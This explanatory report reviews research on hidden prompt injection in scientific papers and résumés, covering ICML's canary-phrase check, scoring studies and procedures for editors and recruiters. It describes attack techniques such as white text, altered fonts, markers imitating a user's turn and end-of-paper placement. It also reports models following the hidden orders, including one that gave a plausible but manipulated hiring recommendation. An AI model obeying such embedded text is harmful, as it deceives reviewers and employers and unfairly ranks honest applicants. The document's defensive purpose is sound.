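In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) first checked whether chatbots and PDF text extractors pick up hidden text. White text and tiny text above a paper's title both reached ChatGPT and appeared in PyMuPDF's output, but neither reached Gemini's web chat. Mistral OCR returned both when given the PDF and neither when given page images, so a product labeled "OCR" may still return text that isn't visible on the page.

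Keuper's main test used 1,000 papers submitted to the 2024 edition of ICLR, another machine learning conference. Ten models reviewed the converted text of each paper under three conditions. In one, a sentence before the paper told the model to give it high scores. In another, the sentence asked for low scores, and the control had no extra sentence. The sentence was added to the model's input, not the PDF, so this test measures only how a model reacts to text that has already reached it. The table gives the share of ratings that were at least "borderline accept" for six of the models.

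| Model | No instruction | Asked for high scores | Asked for low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |

Human reviewers gave such ratings 43% of the time. Most of the models that reacted to the instruction were already so generous that a request for high scores could change little. The request for low scores shows how much one sentence could control the ratings, but authors have no reason to hide such a request in their own papers. Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 barely reacted. All three also gave ratings that weren't on ICLR's scale for more than half of the papers, so they may have been ignoring instructions in general rather than resisting this one.

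Collu and colleagues used the ordinary chat websites, as a hurried reviewer would. They asked four researchers to each write the prompt they would use to get a review, and ran each prompt ten times on 26 papers that ICLR had rejected. They then hid requests for a high score in the PDFs and repeated the tests. One request was phrased as the user's own preference, and the other told the model to play a reviewer who wanted to accept the paper. The table gives average ratings out of 10. The o3 and Gemini tests used only two papers.

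| Model | Papers | No hidden text | User's preference | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 7.93 | 9.79 | 9.01 |
| o3 | 2 | 6.40 | 9.39 | 8.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 7.23 | 7.78 | 8.19 |

Collu and colleagues also tested the five instructions from the arXiv preprints, using two papers and GPT-4o, and found no measurable effect (p = 0.83). Unlike those instructions, their own requests included markers that imitate the start of a user's message. When they removed the markers from the Cyrillic-letter trap, it almost stopped working. This is another reason to delete such markers from a document before a model receives it.

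The arXiv instructions also had little room to raise the scores, since GPT-4o already gave rejected papers about 8 out of 10. Two papers and one model can't rule out a small effect, and a stricter reviewing prompt might leave more room for the scores to rise. However, Lin found in a small test that hidden requests for praise made no difference when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

Lin cites much higher success rates from other studies, including one of 98.6%. But that figure comes from work by Rao and colleagues on detecting AI-written reviews, in which the hidden text is an instruction to leave a mark in the review. A model may follow an instruction to add a harmless phrase but not one to change a score.

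The language of the instruction can also matter. In *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025) hid equivalent instructions in English, Japanese, Chinese and Arabic in about 500 papers accepted by ICML. The Arabic version had little or no effect, but the other three changed scores and decisions substantially. A search for English phrases would therefore miss some instructions that work.

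These experiments used models that are now dated, but a larger test from May 2026 included newer ones. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS (another large machine learning conference), with and without a hidden order to give only a positive review. They hid the order with the altered-font method described earlier, so a search for white or tiny text wouldn't find it.

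The researchers looked at papers that a model had rated below 8 out of 10 without the hidden instruction. The table shows the share of these papers that scored 8 or more with the instruction.

| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.1% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.4% | 69.4% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3% | 71.3% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
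| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the newest model in the test and one of the most vulnerable, so a recent release date does not guarantee resistance. GPT-5.4 and Haiku 4.5 were much more resistant, although part of the difference may come from stricter scoring. GPT-5.4 initially rated 88% to 97% of the papers below 8, and many of them may have needed a larger increase to reach that score.

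The design probably exaggerates the effect somewhat. If a model's ratings vary between runs, some papers that first scored low will score higher on a second run, even without hidden text. Li and colleagues set the models to vary as little as possible, but they don't report a second review of each paper without hidden text, which would have measured the remaining variation. This variation is unlikely to explain changes as large as Gemini's, but GPT-5.4 had few increases, and it could explain many of them.

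In a follow-up with Gemini 3 Flash, the hidden instruction worked best at the end of the paper, and repeating it did not consistently make it more effective. An editor who checks only the first page could therefore miss a single line placed where it works best.

None of these tests followed a paper to a real decision. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also distinguish scores from decisions in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 publications and institutional records. They argue that a score that changes while the science stays the same shows that the AI reviewer is sensitive to the text, but not that the venue would decide differently. ICLR papers usually get three or four reviews, so one inflated score may not be enough to change the decision.

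### ICML's own hidden text

In 2026, ICML used hidden text to catch reviewers who broke its rules on language models, rather than to influence their reviews. The organisers describe two sets of rules in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). Policy A banned any use of language models in reviewing. Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish a review. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said either policy was fine.

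The organisers made a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They hid an instruction in the PDF telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. If a review under Policy A contained both, a person read it to make sure the reviewer wasn't just pointing out the hidden instruction.

The phrases don't have to be strange for this to work. Suppose a person writes a review without seeing the instruction, and the review happens to contain k phrases from a dictionary of N. The chance that the paper's two phrases are both among them is

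k(k − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

With N = 170,000 and, for example, k = 20, this is about 1 in 76 million. The organisers' percentages imply roughly 80,000 reviews, so the chance of even one such coincidence across the conference would be about 1 in 1,000. This protection depends on choosing a new random pair of phrases for each paper, and it wouldn't hold if every paper had the same two common phrases.

The check found 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed to Policy A. ICML deleted these reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases. It also rejected 497 papers (about 2% of all submissions) whose designated "reciprocal reviewer", the person responsible for reviewing other submissions in return, had written one of the 795 reviews.

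The 795 reviews were about 1% of all ICML reviews, but that total includes reviews under Policy B, so the share among Policy A reviews must have been higher. The organisers don't report that share. They expect to have missed many cases because the method was public for almost all of the review period, and a reviewer could remove the instruction or rewrite the model's text. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The organisers suspect that the result depended partly on how a model read the PDF.

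These reviews are also the best evidence so far that hidden text in manuscripts affects real reviewing. In hundreds of cases, a model followed an instruction that was invisible on the page, and the reviewer submitted the result. But the instruction was harmless, so these reviews don't show how often a hidden request for a higher score would have worked.

### Objections to the check

NeurIPS used a similar method in 2026 to enforce its ban on uploading papers to chatbots. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that several reviewers objected. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, argued that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust peer review depends on.

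Auer's experience shows that reviewers can wrongly blame authors for hidden text. He sometimes converts PDFs to Word files for reviewing, and the conversion made some of the hidden text visible. He assumed that the authors had put it there and rejected the first paper. He changed his mind only after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading an online discussion about it. When reviewers asked, the organisers told them not to penalise the papers, but a reviewer who doesn't ask could still blame the authors. Someone who reviews with a screen reader might also encounter the hidden text.

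Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's copy of her own paper. If the telltale phrases were the same too, ICML's calculation of false matches wouldn't apply to NeurIPS. The committee declined to discuss the details because this would make the check less effective. Atito doubts that catching individual reviewers will solve the larger problems of peer review.

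Nihar Shah, who led the check at ICML and shared the method with NeurIPS, calls it feasible and says researchers gave it "overwhelming support". Both sides may be partly right. The ICML check gave strong evidence against people who had agreed not to use AI, but under the penalty, co-authors who may have done nothing wrong also lost a paper. ICML's organisers acknowledged that some papers also lost reviews and needed new reviewers as a result.

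### Rules for authors and reviewers

Conferences now treat an author's hidden request for praise as a serious offence. According to Li and colleagues, ICLR's 2026 policy classifies hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct. *Prompt Injection in Peer Review*, a post on the programming site DEV, reports that ICML forbids prompt injection by authors and may reject the paper or all of its authors' submissions. It adds that ICML told the senior reviewers who oversee papers not to reject a paper just because it contained the organisers' marker.

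The rules are less clear for authors who hide prompts as a trap for reviewers. The Blog of the APA quotes ICML as accepting hidden prompts "intended to detect if LLMs are being used by reviewers". ICLR's rule, as Li and colleagues describe it, makes no such exception. An author who wants to set such a trap should get the organisers' permission first.

Rules on reviewers' use of AI vary more. Lin found in July 2025 that Elsevier and Cell Press banned AI in peer review, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if the reviewer disclosed it. Among the top 100 medical journals, 46% prohibited it, 32% allowed it under certain conditions and 22% gave no guidance. Editors should check whether these rules have changed since. Journals also need a separate rule on what happens to authors who hide text, because a ban on AI reviewing doesn't cover that.

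A venue can also use AI openly. For its 2026 conference, AAAI, an association for AI research, gave every paper an AI-written review without a score, in addition to the human reviews. The organisers then control the model's input and can convert and screen each paper once before the model receives it.

### A procedure for editors

An editor who suspects hidden text has to find out what it is and who put it there. These steps keep the two questions separate:

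1. Save the file exactly as the author submitted it and log its hash. Do this before anyone adds a cover page, line numbers or a marker for reviewers.
2. Compare the extracted text with the rendered pages. Include the last page, the appendices and any supplementary files, and check the metadata and comments as well.
3. Have a person look at each finding on the page and read the whole passage, with a translation if necessary.
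4. Send the passage and its location to the author, and ask who added it, when and why. Hold the paper until the author replies or a stated deadline passes.
5. Decide under the rule that was in force when the author submitted the paper.
6. Record the hash, the passage, the method that found it, the author's reply, the rule and the decision.

A conference that adds its own hidden instructions to PDFs as markers should scan submissions before adding them. If ICML had scanned its PDFs after marking them, every paper would have contained a hidden instruction, and an author's hidden text could have been hard to distinguish from the organisers'. The conference should also keep a list of its markers so it can identify them if a reviewer complains.

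Lin also recommends the comparison in the second step and calls it the "OCR Consistency Test". Some of its findings will be harmless, so a person needs to check them before anyone contacts the author.

| Finding | Possible explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible text that matches a scanned page | OCR software added it | Continue the review |
| Visible instructions in a paper about prompt injection | The paper quotes them as examples | Continue the review |
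| Hidden request for an odd phrase or letter | A trap by the author, or another conference's marker | Ask where it came from, and use a clean copy for review |
| Hidden request for praise or acceptance | An attempt to influence an AI review | Ask the author and apply the rule on manipulation |
| Hidden claims or results that aren't on the page | Leftovers from a draft, or false information for a model | Ask the author to explain each one |

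A manuscript could contain another conference's marker if an author downloads the marked copy of a rejected paper and submits it elsewhere. The author may not know the marker is there. An editor can check for this by asking for the original source file or contacting the earlier conference.

The editor should send the question to all the co-authors, since one of them may have added the text without telling the rest. It should ask for facts without accusing anyone. If an author says that the text was a trap, the editor can check the wording, which supports that explanation if it requests a made-up citation but not if it requests the highest score.

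The editor doesn't have to prove that a model obeyed the instruction. Lin argues in the first version of the paper that a failed attempt is still a breach, and the Connecticut judge took the same approach to Matthew Elliott's filings. But the editor does need to consider whether the text affected the reviews. If any have already arrived, the editor should ask the reviewers whether they used AI, and replace any review that may have come from a model with one by a person working from a printed copy.

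## Hidden text in résumés

Employers usually receive résumés through an applicant tracking system (ATS), software that collects and sorts applications, so they can check every file for hidden text before a model reads it. A journal can't do this when a reviewer quietly uploads a manuscript to a chatbot. Employers' archives also make it possible to estimate how common hidden text is.

### About one résumé in a hundred

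Zhang and colleagues ran HCD, the less resource-intensive of their two detectors, on 196,682 résumés from hireEZ. The résumés came in two datasets, one from hireEZ's candidate-matching product and the other from several companies' applicant tracking systems.

| Dataset | Period | Résumés | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant Match | July 2024 to November 2025 | 83,277 | 993 | 1.19% |
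| ATS | July 2019 to December 2025 | 113,405 | 1,037 | 0.91% |
| Both | | 196,682 | 2,030 | 1.03% |

If HCD's precision stayed at the 86.1% measured in the earlier hand checks, about 1,750 of its 2,030 findings would be true and about 280 would be false alarms. But those checks covered only résumés from the first dataset. HCD's common false alarms include watermark fragments left by conversion software, so it may be less precise on a collection with more converted files.

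Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound because HCD misses some hidden text, but they don't account for false alarms, which inflate the estimate. Removing the false alarms and adding the cases that only the other detector caught gives about 1,850 résumés, or 0.94%, plus any that both detectors missed. Duke University's announcement of the study, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), gives the figure as "at least 1%", which is slightly stronger than the evidence supports.

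### A rise in 2024 and a fall in 2025

In the ATS dataset, the share of résumés flagged stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023. It jumped to about 1.2% in both halves of 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the Applicant Match dataset, it fell from about 1.5% in July 2024 to about 1.0% by late 2025. With about 4,900 résumés a month, chance alone could move a monthly rate by about a quarter of a percentage point, but both datasets show a decline from 2024 to late 2025.

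Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of getting caught caused the fall, but they didn't test either explanation. The rate could also have changed if the companies whose files entered the ATS dataset changed over time.

The prevalence of hidden text fell by about a third between July 2024 and November 2025, but press accounts report a large increase. Kingery writes that "the numbers rose sevenfold" over that period, and Clubic, a French technology site, repeats this as a sevenfold increase in the number of affected résumés. Journal de l'Économie's *CV piégés* restates it as a 700% increase in prevalence, which would be an eightfold rise.

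The number of affected résumés can still have risen. Zhang and colleagues estimated it for the whole platform by multiplying each month's rate by the total number of résumés, and this estimate did go up. If the rate fell from 1.5% to 1.0% while the number rose sevenfold, the total number of résumés must have grown by a factor of

7 × 1.5 / 1.0 = 10.5.

The sevenfold rise would then come entirely from hireEZ handling more résumés. Reviewers would have more flagged files to check, but the rise wouldn't be evidence that applicants had become more likely to hide text.

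The paper's abstract is also confusing because it describes an increase in prevalence over the past one to two years. The increase came in 2024, and by late 2025 the ATS rate was back within its earlier range.

### Hidden skills are more common than hidden orders

Most of the 1% of résumés that were flagged contain no hidden instructions, although Kingery and Black Enterprise's *Job Seekers Use Hidden Resume Prompts To Outsmart AI Screeners* (2026) describe them that way. Data injection, which contains no instruction, accounts for 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the Applicant Match dataset and 95.7% in the ATS dataset. That leaves about 140 résumés with an instruction, or one in 1,400 of all résumés. Clubic and Journal de l'Économie also misreport the 90% that are data injection as subtly worded requests for praise, which would count as instruction injection.

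Lists of skills are the most common kind of hidden data. Others are work experience, certificates, and requirements copied word for word from the job advertisement. (A language model sorted the findings into these types, so the shares are approximate.)

Suppose the library advertises for an archivist who can read old handwriting. One applicant's résumé shows two years of cataloguing, and white text below that lists "palaeography, conservation, digital preservation". A filter that looks for commands lets the list through because it contains none. If the library's software then searches for "palaeography", the results will include this applicant.

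Zhang and colleagues found hidden text listing skills and experience in résumés from as early as 2019, when applicants were probably trying to influence keyword searches, which don't need a language model. Much of what the study counts as prompt injection is therefore an older trick, and an employer that stopped using language models would still have to deal with it.

Newer software often sorts a résumé into fields such as skills, experience and education before comparing it with the job's requirements. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a hidden instruction may get lost at this stage because it doesn't belong in any field, while a hidden skill goes into the skills field. This would explain why applicants prefer data injection, although many may just be following an older practice.

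Filters that look for commands are still somewhat useful. About 60% of the instruction injections combined several well-known techniques, another 28% were simple requests, and none used the strange-looking strings that researchers generate by computer to attack a particular model. Instructions were also more common in the newer dataset (9.5% of findings, compared with 4.3%). They may be increasing, but the two datasets come from different sources.

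### What an added sentence does to a ranking

The hireEZ study measured how often applicants' files contain hidden text. It did not measure whether the text helps them. The résumé data did not include hiring decisions, and the researchers chose not to test attacks on working recruitment systems. Journal de l'Économie is therefore wrong to say the study showed that weaker candidates can overtake stronger ones.

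*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini ranked pools of ten invented applicants for an IT support job. In one pool, all ten had five years' experience, the minimum for the job. In the other, half had ten years and half had five. The researchers added one sentence to a résumé, either praising the applicant or ordering the model to rank the applicant above everyone else. Neither sentence added any skills or experience.

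They measured how many places the applicant gained on average over R rounds:

Δ = (1/R) Σ (rank without the sentence − rank with it).

When only one applicant used the sentence, each condition had 100 rounds. The table gives the average gain in places, followed by the share of rounds in which the applicant moved up. Rank 1 is the best, so a positive average gain is an improvement.

| Applicant with the sentence | DeepSeek, praise | DeepSeek, order | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, order |
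|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pool | 4.2 (86%) | 4.1 (85%) | 0.6 (7%) | 2.4 (60%) |
| Mixed pool, ten years' experience | 1.5 (59%) | 2.0 (79%) | 0.1 (14%) | 1.0 (49%) |
| Mixed pool, five years' experience | 3.0 (41%) | 6.5 (93%) | 0.0 (7%) | 2.6 (46%) |

Ten equal applicants have an average rank of 5.5, so the largest possible average gain is 4.5. The average gain with DeepSeek was 4.2, so a single sentence of praise usually moved the applicant to first place or close to it.

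In the mixed pool, the average rank of the five less experienced applicants is 8 at worst, when the model places all of them at the bottom. A gain of 6.5 places therefore raises their average to 1.5 or better. When the sentence was an order to DeepSeek, weaker candidates must have outranked stronger ones in most rounds, though Baxi and colleagues write that this happens "occasionally". The more experienced applicants gained less, largely because they were already near the top.

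One GPT-4o-mini result is strange. The average gain was 0.638 places, but only 7.4% of rounds showed any improvement, so those improvements must have averaged more than eight places. The paper doesn't explain such large jumps.

Baxi and colleagues also added the sentence to several résumés in the same pool, running 30 rounds per condition. When DeepSeek screened equal applicants, the gain shrank as more of them used the sentence, and almost disappeared once about eight of the ten did. The pattern was the same for GPT-4o-mini with the order. Baxi and colleagues conclude that screening becomes more resilient when manipulation is widespread.

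The ranking doesn't become fairer as more applicants use the hidden sentence. Suppose that k of ten equal applicants use it and the model ranks them all above the rest. Each of them gains (10 − k)/2 places on average, and each of the others loses k/2. If one applicant cheats, they gain 4.5 places and the other nine lose half a place each. If eight cheat, they gain only one place each, but the two honest applicants lose four each. Baxi and colleagues didn't measure these losses.

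Real pools are much closer to the first case. If 1% of résumés contain hidden text, about one in ten pools of ten résumés includes at least one with hidden text, and fewer than one in 200 includes more than one. Hidden text is still rare enough that an applicant who uses it would get nearly the full advantage, if it works at all on the employer's software.

The experiment can't settle that last point. The researchers gave the models plain text, so they didn't test whether hidden text in a PDF would reach them. They used one job advertisement, made years of experience the only difference in quality, and tested an old, small OpenAI model. Most importantly, the sentences contained no false skills, so the results don't cover the most common kind of hidden text in real résumés.

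### False experience and convincing summaries

Mu and colleagues did test false qualifications. They used real job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles, and asked models to label each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match. An attack succeeded if the label improved. These are the success rates on four small open models, without any defence:

| Model | Direct order | Hidden experience | Hidden keywords |
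|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 23.3% | 32.8% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3 8B, without reasoning | 32.5% | 46.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9% | 26.8% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled to 8B | 29.9% | 38.0% | 18.5% |

An invented job worked better than an instruction on all four models, and a list of keywords worked worst. Keyword lists, the most common kind of hidden text in the hireEZ résumés, may therefore be the least effective with a language model, although they could still work well on keyword software. The test differs somewhat from what applicants do because some of the planted text was labeled as hidden, which might have led a model to discount it.

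Switching GPT-5 Mini from minimal to high reasoning cut the average success rate across all the attacks from about 95% to about 21%. An employer that uses the cheapest setting to screen thousands of résumés may therefore be using the one most vulnerable to these attacks.

When an attack does succeed, reasoning may make it harder to notice. In *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, Wirth (2026) had a standard and a reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B assess three invented candidates for a data science job. The résumé of the weakest, a supermarket cashier with a business degree, contained a hidden instruction to recommend him. Both versions followed it. The standard version's recommendation included the false claim that he had worked with Python, which a recruiter could disprove by reading his résumé. The reasoning version's recommendation was based on the argument that, as a native German speaker, he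 would fit best into the Mannheim office. Every fact in that argument could be true, so checking the facts wouldn't expose the attack.

Wirth's study is a set of examples, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it gives recruiters a good reason to read the visible résumé instead of only checking whether the model's summary sounds sensible.

### Applicants' success stories

Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don't know about prompt injection yet, you need to* (2026) describes a Reddit post by an applicant who hid an instruction in his résumé, got an interview within 24 hours and had two more scheduled that week. The employment lawyer who writes the blog says "who knows" whether the hidden text caused the interviews.

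Clubic and Journal de l'Économie report the story of a recent graduate who got one interview from 60 ordinary applications, then six from 30 with hidden text. This comparison doesn't establish that the hidden text helped. If it had no effect, a difference at least this large in her favour would occur by chance in about one in 200 such comparisons. If 2,000 applicants tried the trick, about ten would see a similar result by chance, and the many who saw no benefit would have little reason to post about it. She may also have applied to different employers, improved the rest of her résumé or had better timing.

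Recruiters' anecdotes tend to be about applicants who got caught. People Matters' *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions* reports that the head of InnoCaption, a captioning company, found about 1,500 characters of white text in an application for a legal and compliance job. It also quotes a human resources director who doubts the tactic helps, because recruiters often read applications in batches and stop when they have enough good candidates, so a high score may come too late. These anecdotes are biased in the opposite direction from applicants' stories, because a recruiter who was fooled wouldn't know it.

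### A procedure for recruiters

A recruiter who receives an alert about hidden text has to assess the applicant as well as the file. These steps keep the hidden text from influencing the assessment in either direction:

1. Save the original file and log its hash. Pause any automatic rejection.
2. Compare the rendered pages with the extracted text, and with the fields that the ATS filled in from it.
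3. Have someone who doesn't know about the alert assess the visible résumé against the job's requirements. Discard any score or summary that a model produced from the full text.
4. Have another person review the finding and decide whether the text is really hidden and what it would do.
5. Show the applicant the passage, ask how it got there, and allow reasonable time for an answer.
6. Decide under a written rule that applies to every applicant, and record the reasons.

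The original file matters because an ATS may remove the signs that text was hidden. Mintz (2026), a law firm's guidance for employers, recommends checking résumés for invisible text and mentions that some ATSs strip out formatting, which can make that text visible. A recruiter who reads only the ATS's copy may then think the applicant openly listed skills that were hidden in the original.

The third step also protects other applicants. If a model ranked the whole pool while one résumé contained hidden text, someone else may have lost a place on the shortlist. The employer should rerun the ranking with a clean copy of that résumé.

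**Accidental hidden text.** Tianlong Chen, one of the hireEZ researchers, told Kingery that some applicants may have used templates that already contained hidden text, so the researchers don't assume that these applicants meant harm. The researchers couldn't tell from their hand checks who had added the text, so even the estimated 1,750 true findings may include résumés from applicants who didn't know about it.

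The recruiter can ask which template the applicant used and look at a blank copy. If the blank copy contains the same text, the applicant is probably telling the truth. A list of skills from an unrelated profession also suggests that the text was left over from a template. A word-for-word copy of the employer's job advertisement can't come from an old template, but a résumé-writing service or recruitment agency might have added it without telling the applicant.

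If the explanation holds up, the recruiter should continue with the visible résumé. If the applicant deliberately hid a false qualification, the employer can treat it like any other lie on a résumé. The case is harder when the applicant really has the hidden skill, and the written rule should cover it in advance.

El Balad's *الـCV لم يعد مجرد خبرات.. متقدمون يخفون أوامر سرية لخداع أنظمة التوظيف*, an Arabic news report, describes how the company Zerolook checked about a fifth of 350 résumés for two engineering jobs and found one with a prompt injection. It rejected the applicant, who had relevant experience, and barred them from applying again. An employer should be sure who added the text before imposing a penalty as heavy as a lasting ban. If every employer had automatically rejected the résumés that HCD flagged, about 280 people would have lost a chance at a job because of false alarms,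 assuming the precision of 86.1%.

Employers should run the same check on every applicant instead of picking out groups that seem more likely to cheat. Zhang and colleagues found small differences between groups. In the Applicant Match dataset, for example, 1.29% of applicants in Asia were flagged, compared with 1.23% in Europe and 1.01% in North America. Nearly 99% of applicants in each region were not flagged, so location is almost no help in predicting whether a résumé contains hidden text. The researchers warn against using these differences to screen people.

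### What employers owe applicants

Applicants may hide text partly because they don't know how employers judge them. Sarah Franklin, head of the human resources software company Lattice, told Business Insider that many see recruitment as a "black box", according to People Matters. Deepali Vyas, a recruiting executive, argues in a column summarised by Black Enterprise that automated screening without human judgment rejects good candidates, especially those with unusual careers. She argues that an employer that can't tell a great candidate from a well-prompted one has a bad hiring process.

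This doesn't excuse a false claim, which may take a place on the shortlist from another applicant who had to deal with the same software. But employers could remove some of the uncertainty by showing applicants the text and fields their system extracted and letting them correct mistakes before submitting. Applicants could then find hidden text that came with a template, or restore real skills that the system missed in a two-column layout.

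Clubic reports that French labour law requires employers to inform candidates and consult the works council before using software to select applications. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has begun inspecting recruitment software to check whether employers use an algorithm to select applications, whether they tell candidates about it, and how long they keep the data. An employer that saves suspicious résumés as evidence should therefore set a date for deleting them and limit who can open them.

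The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person. If the law allows such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, that person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. Rejecting an applicant on a detector's score, without anyone looking at the file, could easily fall under this rule.

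The EU's AI Act treats tools that rank or score applicants as high-risk, but the specific duties for them don't apply until December 2027. According to Clubic, the category leaves out tools that only extract keywords. Skills listed in hidden text can mislead those tools too, so the legal category isn't a reliable guide to which software an employer needs to check.

Clubic adds that candidates in France who suspect discrimination by an algorithm can ask a court, before any trial, to have the software's technical logs preserved. Those logs would be of little use if they recorded only a score. To explain a rejection, the employer would need the original file, the text the model received and the name of the person who made the decision.
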